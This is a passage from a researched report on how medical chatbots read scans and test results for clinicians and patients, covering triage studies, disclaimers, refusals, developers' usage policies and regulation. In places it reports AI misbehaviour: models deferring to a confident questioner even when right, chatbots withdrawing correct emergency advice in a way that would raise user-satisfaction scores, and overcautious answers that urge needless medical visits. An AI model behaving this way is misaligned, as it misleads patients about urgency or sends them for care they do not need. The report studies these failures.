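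That argument is strongest for written cases and simulated patients, where someone has already put the important facts into words. It is weaker for scans. On the difficult images in RadLE 2.0, a panel of radiologists scored well above the best general model when the scoring deducted points for confident mistakes. The emergency doctor can also test the patient's reflexes and ask whether the headache came on suddenly. Her errors will overlap less with the chatbot's if she uses what she finds, but more if she uses its answer to decide whether to examine the patient at all.

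### Loss of skill

Checking a machine also depends on skills that doctors keep up through practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to find polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

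The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. But doctors coming to rely on the software would also produce this pattern, and nobody would notice their reliance until the software was missing or wrong.

For students, the worry is that they may never acquire the skill. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* contrasts the view that AI supports learners' reasoning with the view that plausible misinformation misleads it. It discusses a survey in which 372 senior medical students rated their own critical thinking over 12 months of supervised work with diagnostic AI. Self-ratings are a poor way to settle the dispute, because people whose judgment has weakened may not know it. Some medical schools have started to teach students about the problem. *Diagnostic reasoning with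 and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through cases in an application with a built-in chatbot.

### From marks to sentences

Errors of omission should carry over from CAD to chatbots, probably in a worse form. When CAD failed to mark a finding, the radiologist still had the film in front of her. The clinic's app drafts a whole note, such as "lungs clear, heart size normal", and a doctor can approve it without opening the X-ray. Anything the note leaves out looks normal. In *ClinFusion*, leading models left out most findings when writing chest CT reports. The app also reverses the order on Second Look's label, because the doctor sees the machine's opinion before forming her own.

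Radiologists' habit of dismissing CAD's false marks will probably not carry over to chatbots. CAD made visible mistakes on almost every mammogram, so radiologists soon learned that a mark meant little. A chatbot gives one fluent answer, and an emergency doctor learns that it was wrong only if she later hears what the radiologist saw. After several good answers in a row, she would be in the same position as Dratsch's radiologists after they had received ten correct suggestions.

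A mark from computer-aided detection (CAD) was quick to check because it pointed to one spot on the scan. To check a chatbot's answer of "no bleed", a doctor has to read the whole scan, which is the task she wanted help with. CAD's makers also intended it for people who could read the scan themselves and had just done so. General doctors may turn to a chatbot for scans they cannot read well. In the mammography experiment, less experienced readers caught fewer of the machine's errors, which suggests that general doctors will catch fewer of a chatbot's errors than a junior radiologist would.

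Chatbots are also less stable than approved software such as Second Look. Before approval, Second Look's maker ran 25 cancer cases through three machines ten times each, and the system marked the cancer in 745 of the 750 runs. A radiologist could get to know how such a tool behaves. That is harder with a chatbot, which may answer differently when the doctor rephrases her question, and whose developer may replace the model next month.

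One advantage of free text is that a doctor can ask a chatbot to explain its answer and challenge the reply. But the chatbot may give in even when it was right, because models tend to defer to a confident questioner. If the doctor types her own impression first, as CAD's label would suggest, the second opinion is no longer independent. Everett's procedure avoided this by having the model assess each case separately, which a doctor using a consumer chatbot has to arrange herself.

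A large study first showed how the ImageChecker was performing in ordinary clinics nine years after its approval. Researchers could measure this only because cancer registries recorded which women were later diagnosed with cancer. No registry links what a doctor asks a chatbot to what happens to the patient.

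## What patients do with a chatbot's reading

A patient who uploads her own results to a chatbot usually lacks the training a doctor would use to check its reading, but she still has to judge the answer and decide whether to go to hospital. Neither off-label use nor the learned intermediary doctrine describes her situation well, because both assume that a doctor stands between the maker and the patient.

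### Why patients see results first

American patients have long had a right to their records, but privacy rules gave clinics up to thirty days to provide them, and a doctor usually saw the results first. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which also took some decision support software out of device regulation, banned "information blocking", meaning unreasonable interference with access to health records. The ban has covered health care providers since 5 April 2021. ONC's *New study shows patients prefer immediate access to test results*, a page from the federal office for health IT, explains that patients may now see a result at the same time as the doctor who ordered it. According to federal guidance quoted in Reed Smith's *The rise and withdrawal of the requestor preferences exception*, a hospital that delays lab results so that a clinician can review them first is probably breaking the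 rule.

Most hospitals therefore release results immediately. Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026) reports a study in which 68.6% of US adults saw their results before hearing from a clinician. Only 6.6% said they understood them poorly, but people who misread a result may not know it. *Does Transparency Promote Engagement?* (2025) found that patients at a large New York cancer centre read 14% more pathology and radiology reports after the change.

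In *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, a survey of 8,139 patients at four academic medical centres, 96% wanted results released immediately, even if nobody had reviewed them. Worry was more common among respondents with abnormal results (16.5%) than among those with normal results (5%), according to *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*. Patients also ask more questions, which a chatbot can answer at any hour. A Vanderbilt University researcher quoted in GovCIO Media's *HHS Considers Updates to Information-Blocking, Access Rule* said that messages to care teams within six hours of a patient seeing a result had doubled.

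Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update* describes laws in Kentucky and Texas that delay the release of reports likely to show cancer, and of tests that could reveal genetic markers, by about three days. There, a report of a probable tumour finished on Friday evening would reach the patient on Monday, while a report of a collapsed lung would still reach her on Friday.

### What patients ask

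In KFF's spring poll, 27% of adults had used AI to look up physical symptoms or conditions, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care. The second group matters most for safety because the AI's answer may change what they do that day.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. General information was the largest category in every country. Questions about symptoms and about managing a condition made up roughly another third, and some of those asked what a test result meant. About half of the conversations concerned the user's own health. In Nigeria, women asked about a dependant in 11% of their health conversations and men in 1%, so the person reading the answer is sometimes not the patient.

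### Good models, poor results

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised study and the best test of whether chatbots help the public. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

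The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked each to play the patient in up to two scenarios. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. They were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

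| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to just under half of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose the level of care. About 43% of those answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

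When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with a participant they did so only about 69% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the participant mentioned more of them later in only seven of those. One user with gallstones never said where the pain was or how bad it was.

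Even more was lost after the chatbot had named the right condition, since participants included only about half of those correct suggestions in their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

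Small differences in wording could also change the advice. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden onset points to a bleed, but the other symptoms could have meant meningitis, so the second answer was still dangerous.

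The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each. A frightened patient might try harder, or describe her symptoms even less clearly. The models are two years old, and the newest ones may produce better questions. Bean and colleagues overstate their result in a public summary that says people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. That holds for naming the condition, but there was no difference in choosing the right level of care.

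### Who leads the conversation

A doctor taking a history asks about things the patient doesn't know are important. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether a chatbot can do the same. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version followed the user's lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before or while suggesting diagnoses. The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate, measured by whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included one the user had received from a clinician.

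The chatbot also beat clinicians who wrote their own lists from the same transcripts, though the comparison favored the chatbot because the clinicians could not ask questions or examine anyone. Only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis, and the study scored the names of conditions, not the advice on how soon to get help. But together with the British trial, it suggests that part of the problem in 2024 was leaving patients to decide what to say. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing triage, similarly argues that when a patient has given too little information, a few targeted questions with brief precautions may serve her better than a long answer that mixes self-care tips and emergency warnings.

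### The 52% figure

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot days after its launch. They wrote 60 short cases in 30 pairs. One case in each pair included measurements such as blood results, and the other gave only symptoms and history. They then varied whether the patient was Black or white and a man or a woman, whether a relative had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This made 16 variants of each case and 960 answers. The chatbot had to choose one of four lettered options, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

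Half of the cases had a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Cases | Chatbot correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% attracted the most attention, and Digital Health ran the headline *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. The figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot under-triaged 33 of them, meaning it rated the emergency as less urgent than it was, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. After a reviewer noted how few emergencies the test contained, the team added strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta,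 and the chatbot recognised the emergency in all 128 new answers. Including those answers, it under-triaged 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the chatbot under-triages real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions.

The results on measurements are directly relevant to patients who upload lab reports, and the prompt for those cases had the patient explain that her results had just appeared on her portal. For people who could safely stay at home, adding measurements raised the chatbot's accuracy from 5% to 66%, presumably because normal values gave it a reason to reassure them. In diabetic ketoacidosis, relying on normal values led to worse advice. From symptoms alone, the chatbot sent all 16 patients to the emergency department. With blood results, it told 5 of the 16 to see a doctor within a day or two, in one case calling potassium and creatinine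 levels "reassuring" although other values showed acid building up.

A relative's remark that the symptoms were nothing much also changed some of the advice, although it had no medical value. In cases where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The published odds ratio of 11.7 is larger than that fourfold rise suggests because it compares variants of the same case. Only three of those 480 answers fell below the range the doctors accepted, so the remark seldom made acceptable advice dangerous in this test. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect.

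### How the test format changes the score

One of the study's peer reviewers doubted that real patients would write such prompts or want a single letter in reply. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered, and their two experiments suggest different answers.

In the first, they gave five models 17 new scenarios. The models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% when they answered ordinary messages in their own words. The gap was much wider on one asthma case. When the models had to pick a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in every run when they could write freely. Two Claude models got the case right in both formats.

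The second experiment used the 60 original cases and six models. A doctor checked that the versions rewritten in a patient's voice kept the facts and the urgency.

| Wording of the case and form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged, 4 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
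| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free answers scored worse, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier claim that natural conversation corrects the models' triage. They attribute the reversal partly to the scoring, in which two AI judges turned each free answer into a letter. In the four emergency cases, every free answer that the judges marked as under-triage had told the patient to get seen the same day, which the judges counted as "within 24–48 hours" rather than as an emergency. A typical reply told the diabetic patient who gave only symptoms to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not check. The judges scored the main recommendation and ignored the conditions attached to it, which appeared in about 60% of all free answers.

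Their critique undermines 52% as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that the chatbots are safe. The team tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health, and a single doctor audited a small sample of the answers. Conditional advice also depends on the patient owning a ketone meter, using it correctly and remembering the threshold. The British participants lost about half of the correct suggestions they received, and those were simpler to follow.

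A longer conversation does not always help either. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test three health chatbots, for hearing problems in South Africa, diabetes in Kenya and a respiratory programme in India. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies but withdrew the advice later in the conversation. Withdrawing it would have raised their scores on measures such as user satisfaction. The developers corrected the fault before releasing the revised safety layer or expanding the services.

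Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the donated ChatGPT conversations instead of invented patients. An AI judge found a high-risk answer in 21% to 26% of them, depending on the country. When the judge was also given what the user had revealed in earlier chats, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. The judge rated fitness advice, for example, as much riskier when it had information about the user's medical conditions. One high-risk answer put a whole conversation in the high-risk group, so longer conversations had more chances to be counted. The judge was a model, not a clinician, and nobody knows whether any of these users came to harm.

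### Trust in wrong answers

Patients could still protect themselves from bad advice if they could recognize it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that doctors had already answered on HealthTap, an online medical forum. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

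Three hundred members of the public then took part in three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. In the second, without knowing the source, they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow them.

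The study used a model that is now several generations old, and it may slightly overstate how gullible the public is. Physicians had rated some of the "low accuracy" answers mostly "maybe", so those answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The doctors' forum replies were sometimes hurried and hard to read, and participants had no illness of their own to worry about. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that laypeople can spot a poor medical answer by reading it, and today's chatbots write more fluently.

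People say they are more careful with advice when they know it comes from a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that people intended to follow a chatbot's advice less than a doctor's. Most of that evidence concerns intentions. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in which only 4% of recent users strongly trusted AI's health information and a third distrusted it, but some acted on it anyway.

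### Whether they then see a doctor

KFF found that 58% of adults who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Younger people were less likely to follow up. About one in five of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up with a provider, roughly twice the share among older adults.

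Not following up is often sensible. A person who learns that a slightly low vitamin D result is common doesn't need an appointment that week. Gallup more usefully asked whether AI's advice had kept people from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen", and 14% of recent users said it had (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which looks high, because 14% of the quarter of adults who have used AI for health is about 9 million. The survey doesn't distinguish people who avoided a wasted trip from people who missed a diagnosis. In the same survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, which excludes unsafe advice they didn't recognise.

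### What patients gain

Many people who turn to a chatbot cannot quickly see a provider. In KFF's poll, 19% of those who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, rising to 38% among users under 30. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. In the same survey, 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had once dismissed or ignored them.

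Chatbots also help people who do see doctors. Of recent users in the Gallup survey, 59% had researched a question before a visit and 56% after one. Almost half (46%) felt more confident talking to their provider, 22% said AI had helped them find a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a family physicians' blog post, criticises chatbots for triage but accepts that they can translate jargon, summarise test results and prepare questions for an appointment.

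Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report that ChatGPT had identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Such stories are good evidence that a chatbot can sometimes find what doctors have missed. They don't show how often this happens, because newspapers don't report the cases where a chatbot's wrong suggestion led to months of tests.

### Better or worse than what?

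Showing that chatbots help or harm patients requires a comparison with what those patients would otherwise do, and few studies make that comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots help people who can't see a doctor | The same people with no advice | Surveys of users' own opinions |
| Chatbots are worse than searching the web | People who search | Bean and colleagues: worse at naming the condition, no different at choosing care |
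| Chatbots miss too many emergencies | A nurse line, or the patient's own judgment | Ramaswamy and colleagues tested neither |
| Chatbots improve appointments | Patients who prepare without one | Surveys of users' own opinions |

Doctors and nurses also make triage mistakes. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a conventional symptom checker on real cases that someone had originally triaged wrongly, and the checker got 91% of them right. Because the test included only past mistakes, it can't show whether the software would do better than a nurse overall. The paper also cites studies in which laypeople on their own were right 47% to 62% of the time. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, thinks human clinicians are still better at real-world triage. A nurse on the phone can hear that a caller is short of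 breath and ask her to count her breaths. No study described here randomly assigned ill people to a chatbot or a nurse.

Web search is a modest standard to compare chatbots against. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, search results are often fragmented and can push rare, severe diseases to the top, which increases anxiety. Search is also becoming harder to separate from AI. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results when the British control group searched in 2024, but 55% of recent users in the Gallup survey had got health information from them.

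Whether a chatbot's mistake can hurt a patient also depends on what she would have done without it. Suppose 100 people at home have a real emergency. A chatbot recognises 80 of the emergencies and reassures the other 20 people, and half of those who had planned otherwise follow its advice. If 20 people had meant to go to hospital, the chatbot persuades 32 more to go and keeps 2 at home, so 50 go. If 90 had meant to go, it persuades 4 more and keeps 9 at home, so 85 go. The same chatbot more than doubles the number who go in the first case and reduces it in the second.

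Most people who ask about a portal result on a Friday evening are probably closer to the first group. Nobody has told them that anything is wrong, and the British participants underestimated urgency whichever source they used. A correct warning about a collapsed lung could be the only one such a patient gets before Monday, while false reassurance may not change what she does. Asking first is much riskier for someone with chest pain who was about to call an ambulance.

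## Which safeguards work and who can apply them

A patient who asks a chatbot about her X-ray decides what to ask and what to do next. Other people have already made most of the choices that determine how safe the answer is. The model developer trains the model and sets the terms of use, the product maker adds instructions and warnings, and a hospital chooses the tools for its staff. Researchers have counted how often some of these safeguards appear, but have rarely tested whether they help patients.

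### What the developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective from 29 October that year, banned using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, unless a suitable professional took part. Read literally, this covered a patient asking whether her X-ray could wait until Monday, but ChatGPT kept answering such questions. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, concluded that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health ten weeks after the policy took effect.

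The current version removes most of that contradiction. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional. This covers the company behind the clinic's app, which therefore needs a clinician's involvement, but not a patient asking about her own results. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds a licence, or automate high-stakes medical actions without human review.

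These rules apply to OpenAI's customers, but OpenAI itself offers something close to what it forbids them to build. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", a statement the July launch announcement did not include. The page also says that users can select a lab result and get an explanation without typing a question, and that ChatGPT may send them updates when new medical records arrive.

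Anthropic's *Usage Policy* classifies interpreting someone's test results to diagnose or triage them as high-risk. A qualified person with authority to change the output must review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it, and the patient must know that AI was involved. Explaining a diagnosis that a professional has already given is exempt. Claude could therefore explain a radiologist's report without a reviewer, but interpreting an X-ray that no professional has read is high-risk. It is unclear how a patient alone at home could meet the review requirement. The *Usage Policy Update* from August 2025 limited the requirement to outputs shown to consumers. The current policy also covers decisions, so it applies to a clinic that acts on an app's reading.

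Google's terms for developers are stricter. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) bars developers from using the service in clinical practice, to provide medical advice, or for anything that needs a device regulator's clearance. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a summary of the terms from May 2026, still lists bans on clinical and device-regulated uses. An app company that wanted FDA clearance would have to get its model another way, perhaps through Google's cloud services, which have separate terms.

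A developer can enforce its policy by suspending an account, which neither a hospital nor a patient can do. But the developer first has to notice the violation, and the blood-test tool that Freyer and colleagues found was in OpenAI's own GPT Store.

### Disclaimers

The best-known count of warnings in chatbots' answers is *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, by Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou. In early 2025 they gave successive models 1,500 medical images and 500 questions that people had typed into search engines, repeating each three times. A typical prompt was "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to consult a doctor did not count.

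The reported fall in disclaimers, to about 1% of answers in 2025, varied across models. The 2022 figure for questions comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the four 2025 models that read images, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one for 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the mammograms and skin photographs. A simple average of the four would be about 10%. More accurate models also gave fewer disclaimers, but this may only mean that newer models differ from older ones in both respects.

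Later counts of disclaimers depend heavily on the definition. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the audit of mental health answers, 11% of 35,055 answers contained a disclaimer and 85% advised seeing a professional. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted either kind of statement and found that 99% of answers had at least one. Rates also depend on the model and prompt. Qwen 3.5 Plus gave a disclaimer in 91% of its mental health answers, while 21 other models did so in fewer than 2%. GPT-4o gave one in 97% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, according to *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, but its November 2024 version gave none in its answers about mammograms in the earlier study.

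Chatbots may include fewer warnings in answers about images than in answers about text, although images are harder for them. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, 83% of answers to written questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave no disclaimers in their answers about images, but each answered only five image questions.

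Disclaimers would be more useful if they appeared mainly on bad answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether they do, using ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have been little help to a patient trying to tell safe answers from dangerous ones.

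The evidence that disclaimers change behaviour is thin. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people judged 15 chatbot answers, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion. Accuracy had the strongest association with trust, but 27% of participants accepted inaccurate advice about chest pain and 36% about a headache with disturbed vision. The researchers labelled the answers accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician's check, and did not vary the disclaimers independently of the other features. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a school student's survey of 52 people, found that the position of a disclaimer made no significant difference.

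Labelling advice as AI-generated also does little. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, found that participants considered advice from a human nurse somewhat more credible than the AI's, but whether the advice matched their expectations mattered more. So a patient who expects to hear that her X-ray can wait may believe the chatbot despite the label. These studies asked people what they would do, and none followed patients to see whether a warning led them to see a doctor.

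### Refusals and their cost

A refusal is a stronger safeguard than a disclaimer because it gives the patient no reading to trust. A developer can train a model to decline to interpret diagnostic images, and a product maker can block them in its own app. But *TAF-MED* (2026) found that models' refusals to people who said they planned to treat themselves weakened over a longer conversation, much more in some models than in others.

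Refusing too often also does harm. *Position* (2025) argues that overcautious health answers increase anxiety and lead to unnecessary medical visits. In its test of 21 questions, Gemini recommended unnecessary visits much more often than GPT-5 or Qwen. When asked about close contact with a softball bat, both Gemini and Qwen urged immediate medical attention for rabies. In another question, the user explained that doctors had probably ruled out anything life-threatening, but Gemini still generically suggested seeing a provider if worried. The test was small, and those models are now old.

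A chatbot that declines to read a scan can still help by asking about symptoms. Suppose 1,000 people upload chest X-rays over a weekend and 10 need treatment that night. Seven of the 10, and 50 of the other 990, have chest pain or are short of breath. A chatbot that asks about symptoms without reading the images could send 57 people to hospital, 7 of whom need it, while one that simply refused would warn none of the 10. A chatbot that reads the images with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would send 107, 8 of whom need it. Reading the images therefore finds one more emergency and causes 49 more needless trips. The case for reading them would be stronger if the model were more accurate or if more of the emergencies caused no symptoms.

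The evidence for having chatbots ask for missing history is better than for most of these measures. In Google's randomised study of Fitbit users, the chatbots that interviewed the user were better at diagnosis. Models vary in how often they ask. On the children's hip X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro asked for more clinical information in 98% of its answers, and Claude and GPT-4o did so in about 61%. OpenAI says its newer models are better at asking for context and recognising when someone needs urgent care, but it bases this on its own evaluations, not on patient outcomes.

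A model can also decline only the readings where its confidence is low. Users lose less this way than if it refused everything, but the safeguard works only as well as the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Blood tests allow a simpler safeguard because the laboratory has already produced a number. A product maker could program an urgent message to appear whenever potassium passed a limit set by doctors, whatever the model wrote. UpDoc's designers used similar fixed rules for insulin doses. Anthropic exempts fixed rules from its review requirement when the model exercises no judgment about the patient. But a rule that checked only potassium would miss cases like the diabetic emergency in which ChatGPT Health called the potassium level reassuring. It would also fail if the patient typed the number in the wrong unit. None of the chatbot studies described here tested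 such a rule.

### What a hospital can control

ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates medical accidents and tests equipment, ranked the misuse of chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes how ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place the return electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which could burn a patient. Other chatbots invented body parts and recommended unnecessary tests.

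These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, notes in *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* that ECRI tested general chatbots but not health products such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence. ECRI also describes chatbots as programmed to always give an answer, but some models now abstain on difficult scans.

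ECRI advises health systems to set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and audit the tools' performance regularly. Professional bodies give similar advice. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (Kinross, Lam and colleagues, 2025) recommends that British and Irish colorectal surgeons create an AI committee, appoint a chief AI officer and continuously monitor AI devices against agreed performance measures. About a third of the 122 surgeons surveyed already used AI in clinical settings, and 86% saw the lack of regulatory guidance as a barrier. The proposed monitoring covers medical devices, so it would not automatically cover a surgeon who uses a consumer chatbot on her phone.

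Privacy law gives hospitals a firmer reason to stop staff from pasting scans into public chatbots. In the United States, a hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles identifiable patient records on its behalf. OpenAI does not offer this agreement for Health in ChatGPT and directs clinicians to ChatGPT for Clinicians and hospitals to ChatGPT for Healthcare. In its 2024 terms, Google warned that human reviewers might read material sent to its free developer service and told users not to submit personal information.

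A hospital can block chatbot websites on its own computers but not on the emergency doctor's phone. A ban also leaves her question about the head CT unanswered. She is more likely to follow the rule if the hospital gives her an approved tool or a radiologist she can call at night. The hospital can also log every image and answer from an approved tool, which it can't do for conversations on private phones, and compare the answers with the radiologist's later report. The hospital could then measure how often the tool misses a bleed and how often doctors follow it when it does.

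No trial described here tested whether governance committees or bans on public chatbots reduce harm. The closest evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which fixed in advance how radiologists would use one mammography program. The evidence on training alone is less reassuring, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training.

The emergency doctor can also protect her patient by examining him before she asks the chatbot, and by sending it the whole scan if the product accepts one. ECRI advises patients to check a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source. That is sound advice, but on a Friday evening a patient may be using the chatbot because she can't reach one.

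### Reporting harm

When a device maker in the United States learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it must report this to the FDA, generally within 30 days. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and the EU has similar rules. If Viz.ai's software fails to flag a blocked artery and the patient dies, the company may have to file a report with the FDA. A company whose chatbot is not a device has no such duty under device law, even if the chatbot misses the same blockage.

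Anthropic invites users to report inaccurate or harmful answers by email or through a button in the product. Device law does not require the company to count these reports or pass them to a regulator, so outsiders learn about harm mainly from lawsuits, news reports and researchers' tests.

Mandatory reporting can reveal a cluster of similar failures, such as several missed bleeds soon after an update, that no single doctor would notice. It would not give regulators an error rate, because a maker can report only the injuries it hears about, and a patient who went home with a collapsed lung may never connect her injury with the chatbot's answer.

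### When the model changes

The clinic's app sends each X-ray to a model that it identifies by name. If that name refers to the developer's latest version, the developer can replace the model without any change to the app. The clinic's test results would then be for a model it no longer uses.

Sharma and colleagues found that the version of GPT-4o released in May 2024 gave a disclaimer for 11.7% of mammograms, the August version for 1.7% and the November version for none. An app maker that had tested the May version and relied on its disclaimers could have lost them in six months without changing its own code.

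FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) applies an older rule about bought-in software to this problem. A maker that uses such software "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the safety of its device. The FDA warned that changes to the underlying model could alter a device's performance or even its intended use. As an example of a blurred boundary, it described a program that summarises a consultation and adds a diagnosis nobody had raised. An update could similarly turn the clinic's app from a writing aid into a diagnostic product.

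Hall Render advises companies to negotiate for control over versions, notice of updates and the right to audit. If the developer offers dated versions of the model, a maker can also keep its app on one and switch to the next only after testing it. The developer could commit to giving notice in a master file, but filing one would be voluntary. US device makers can sometimes agree on some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, but changes to a general-purpose model are hard to specify beforehand.

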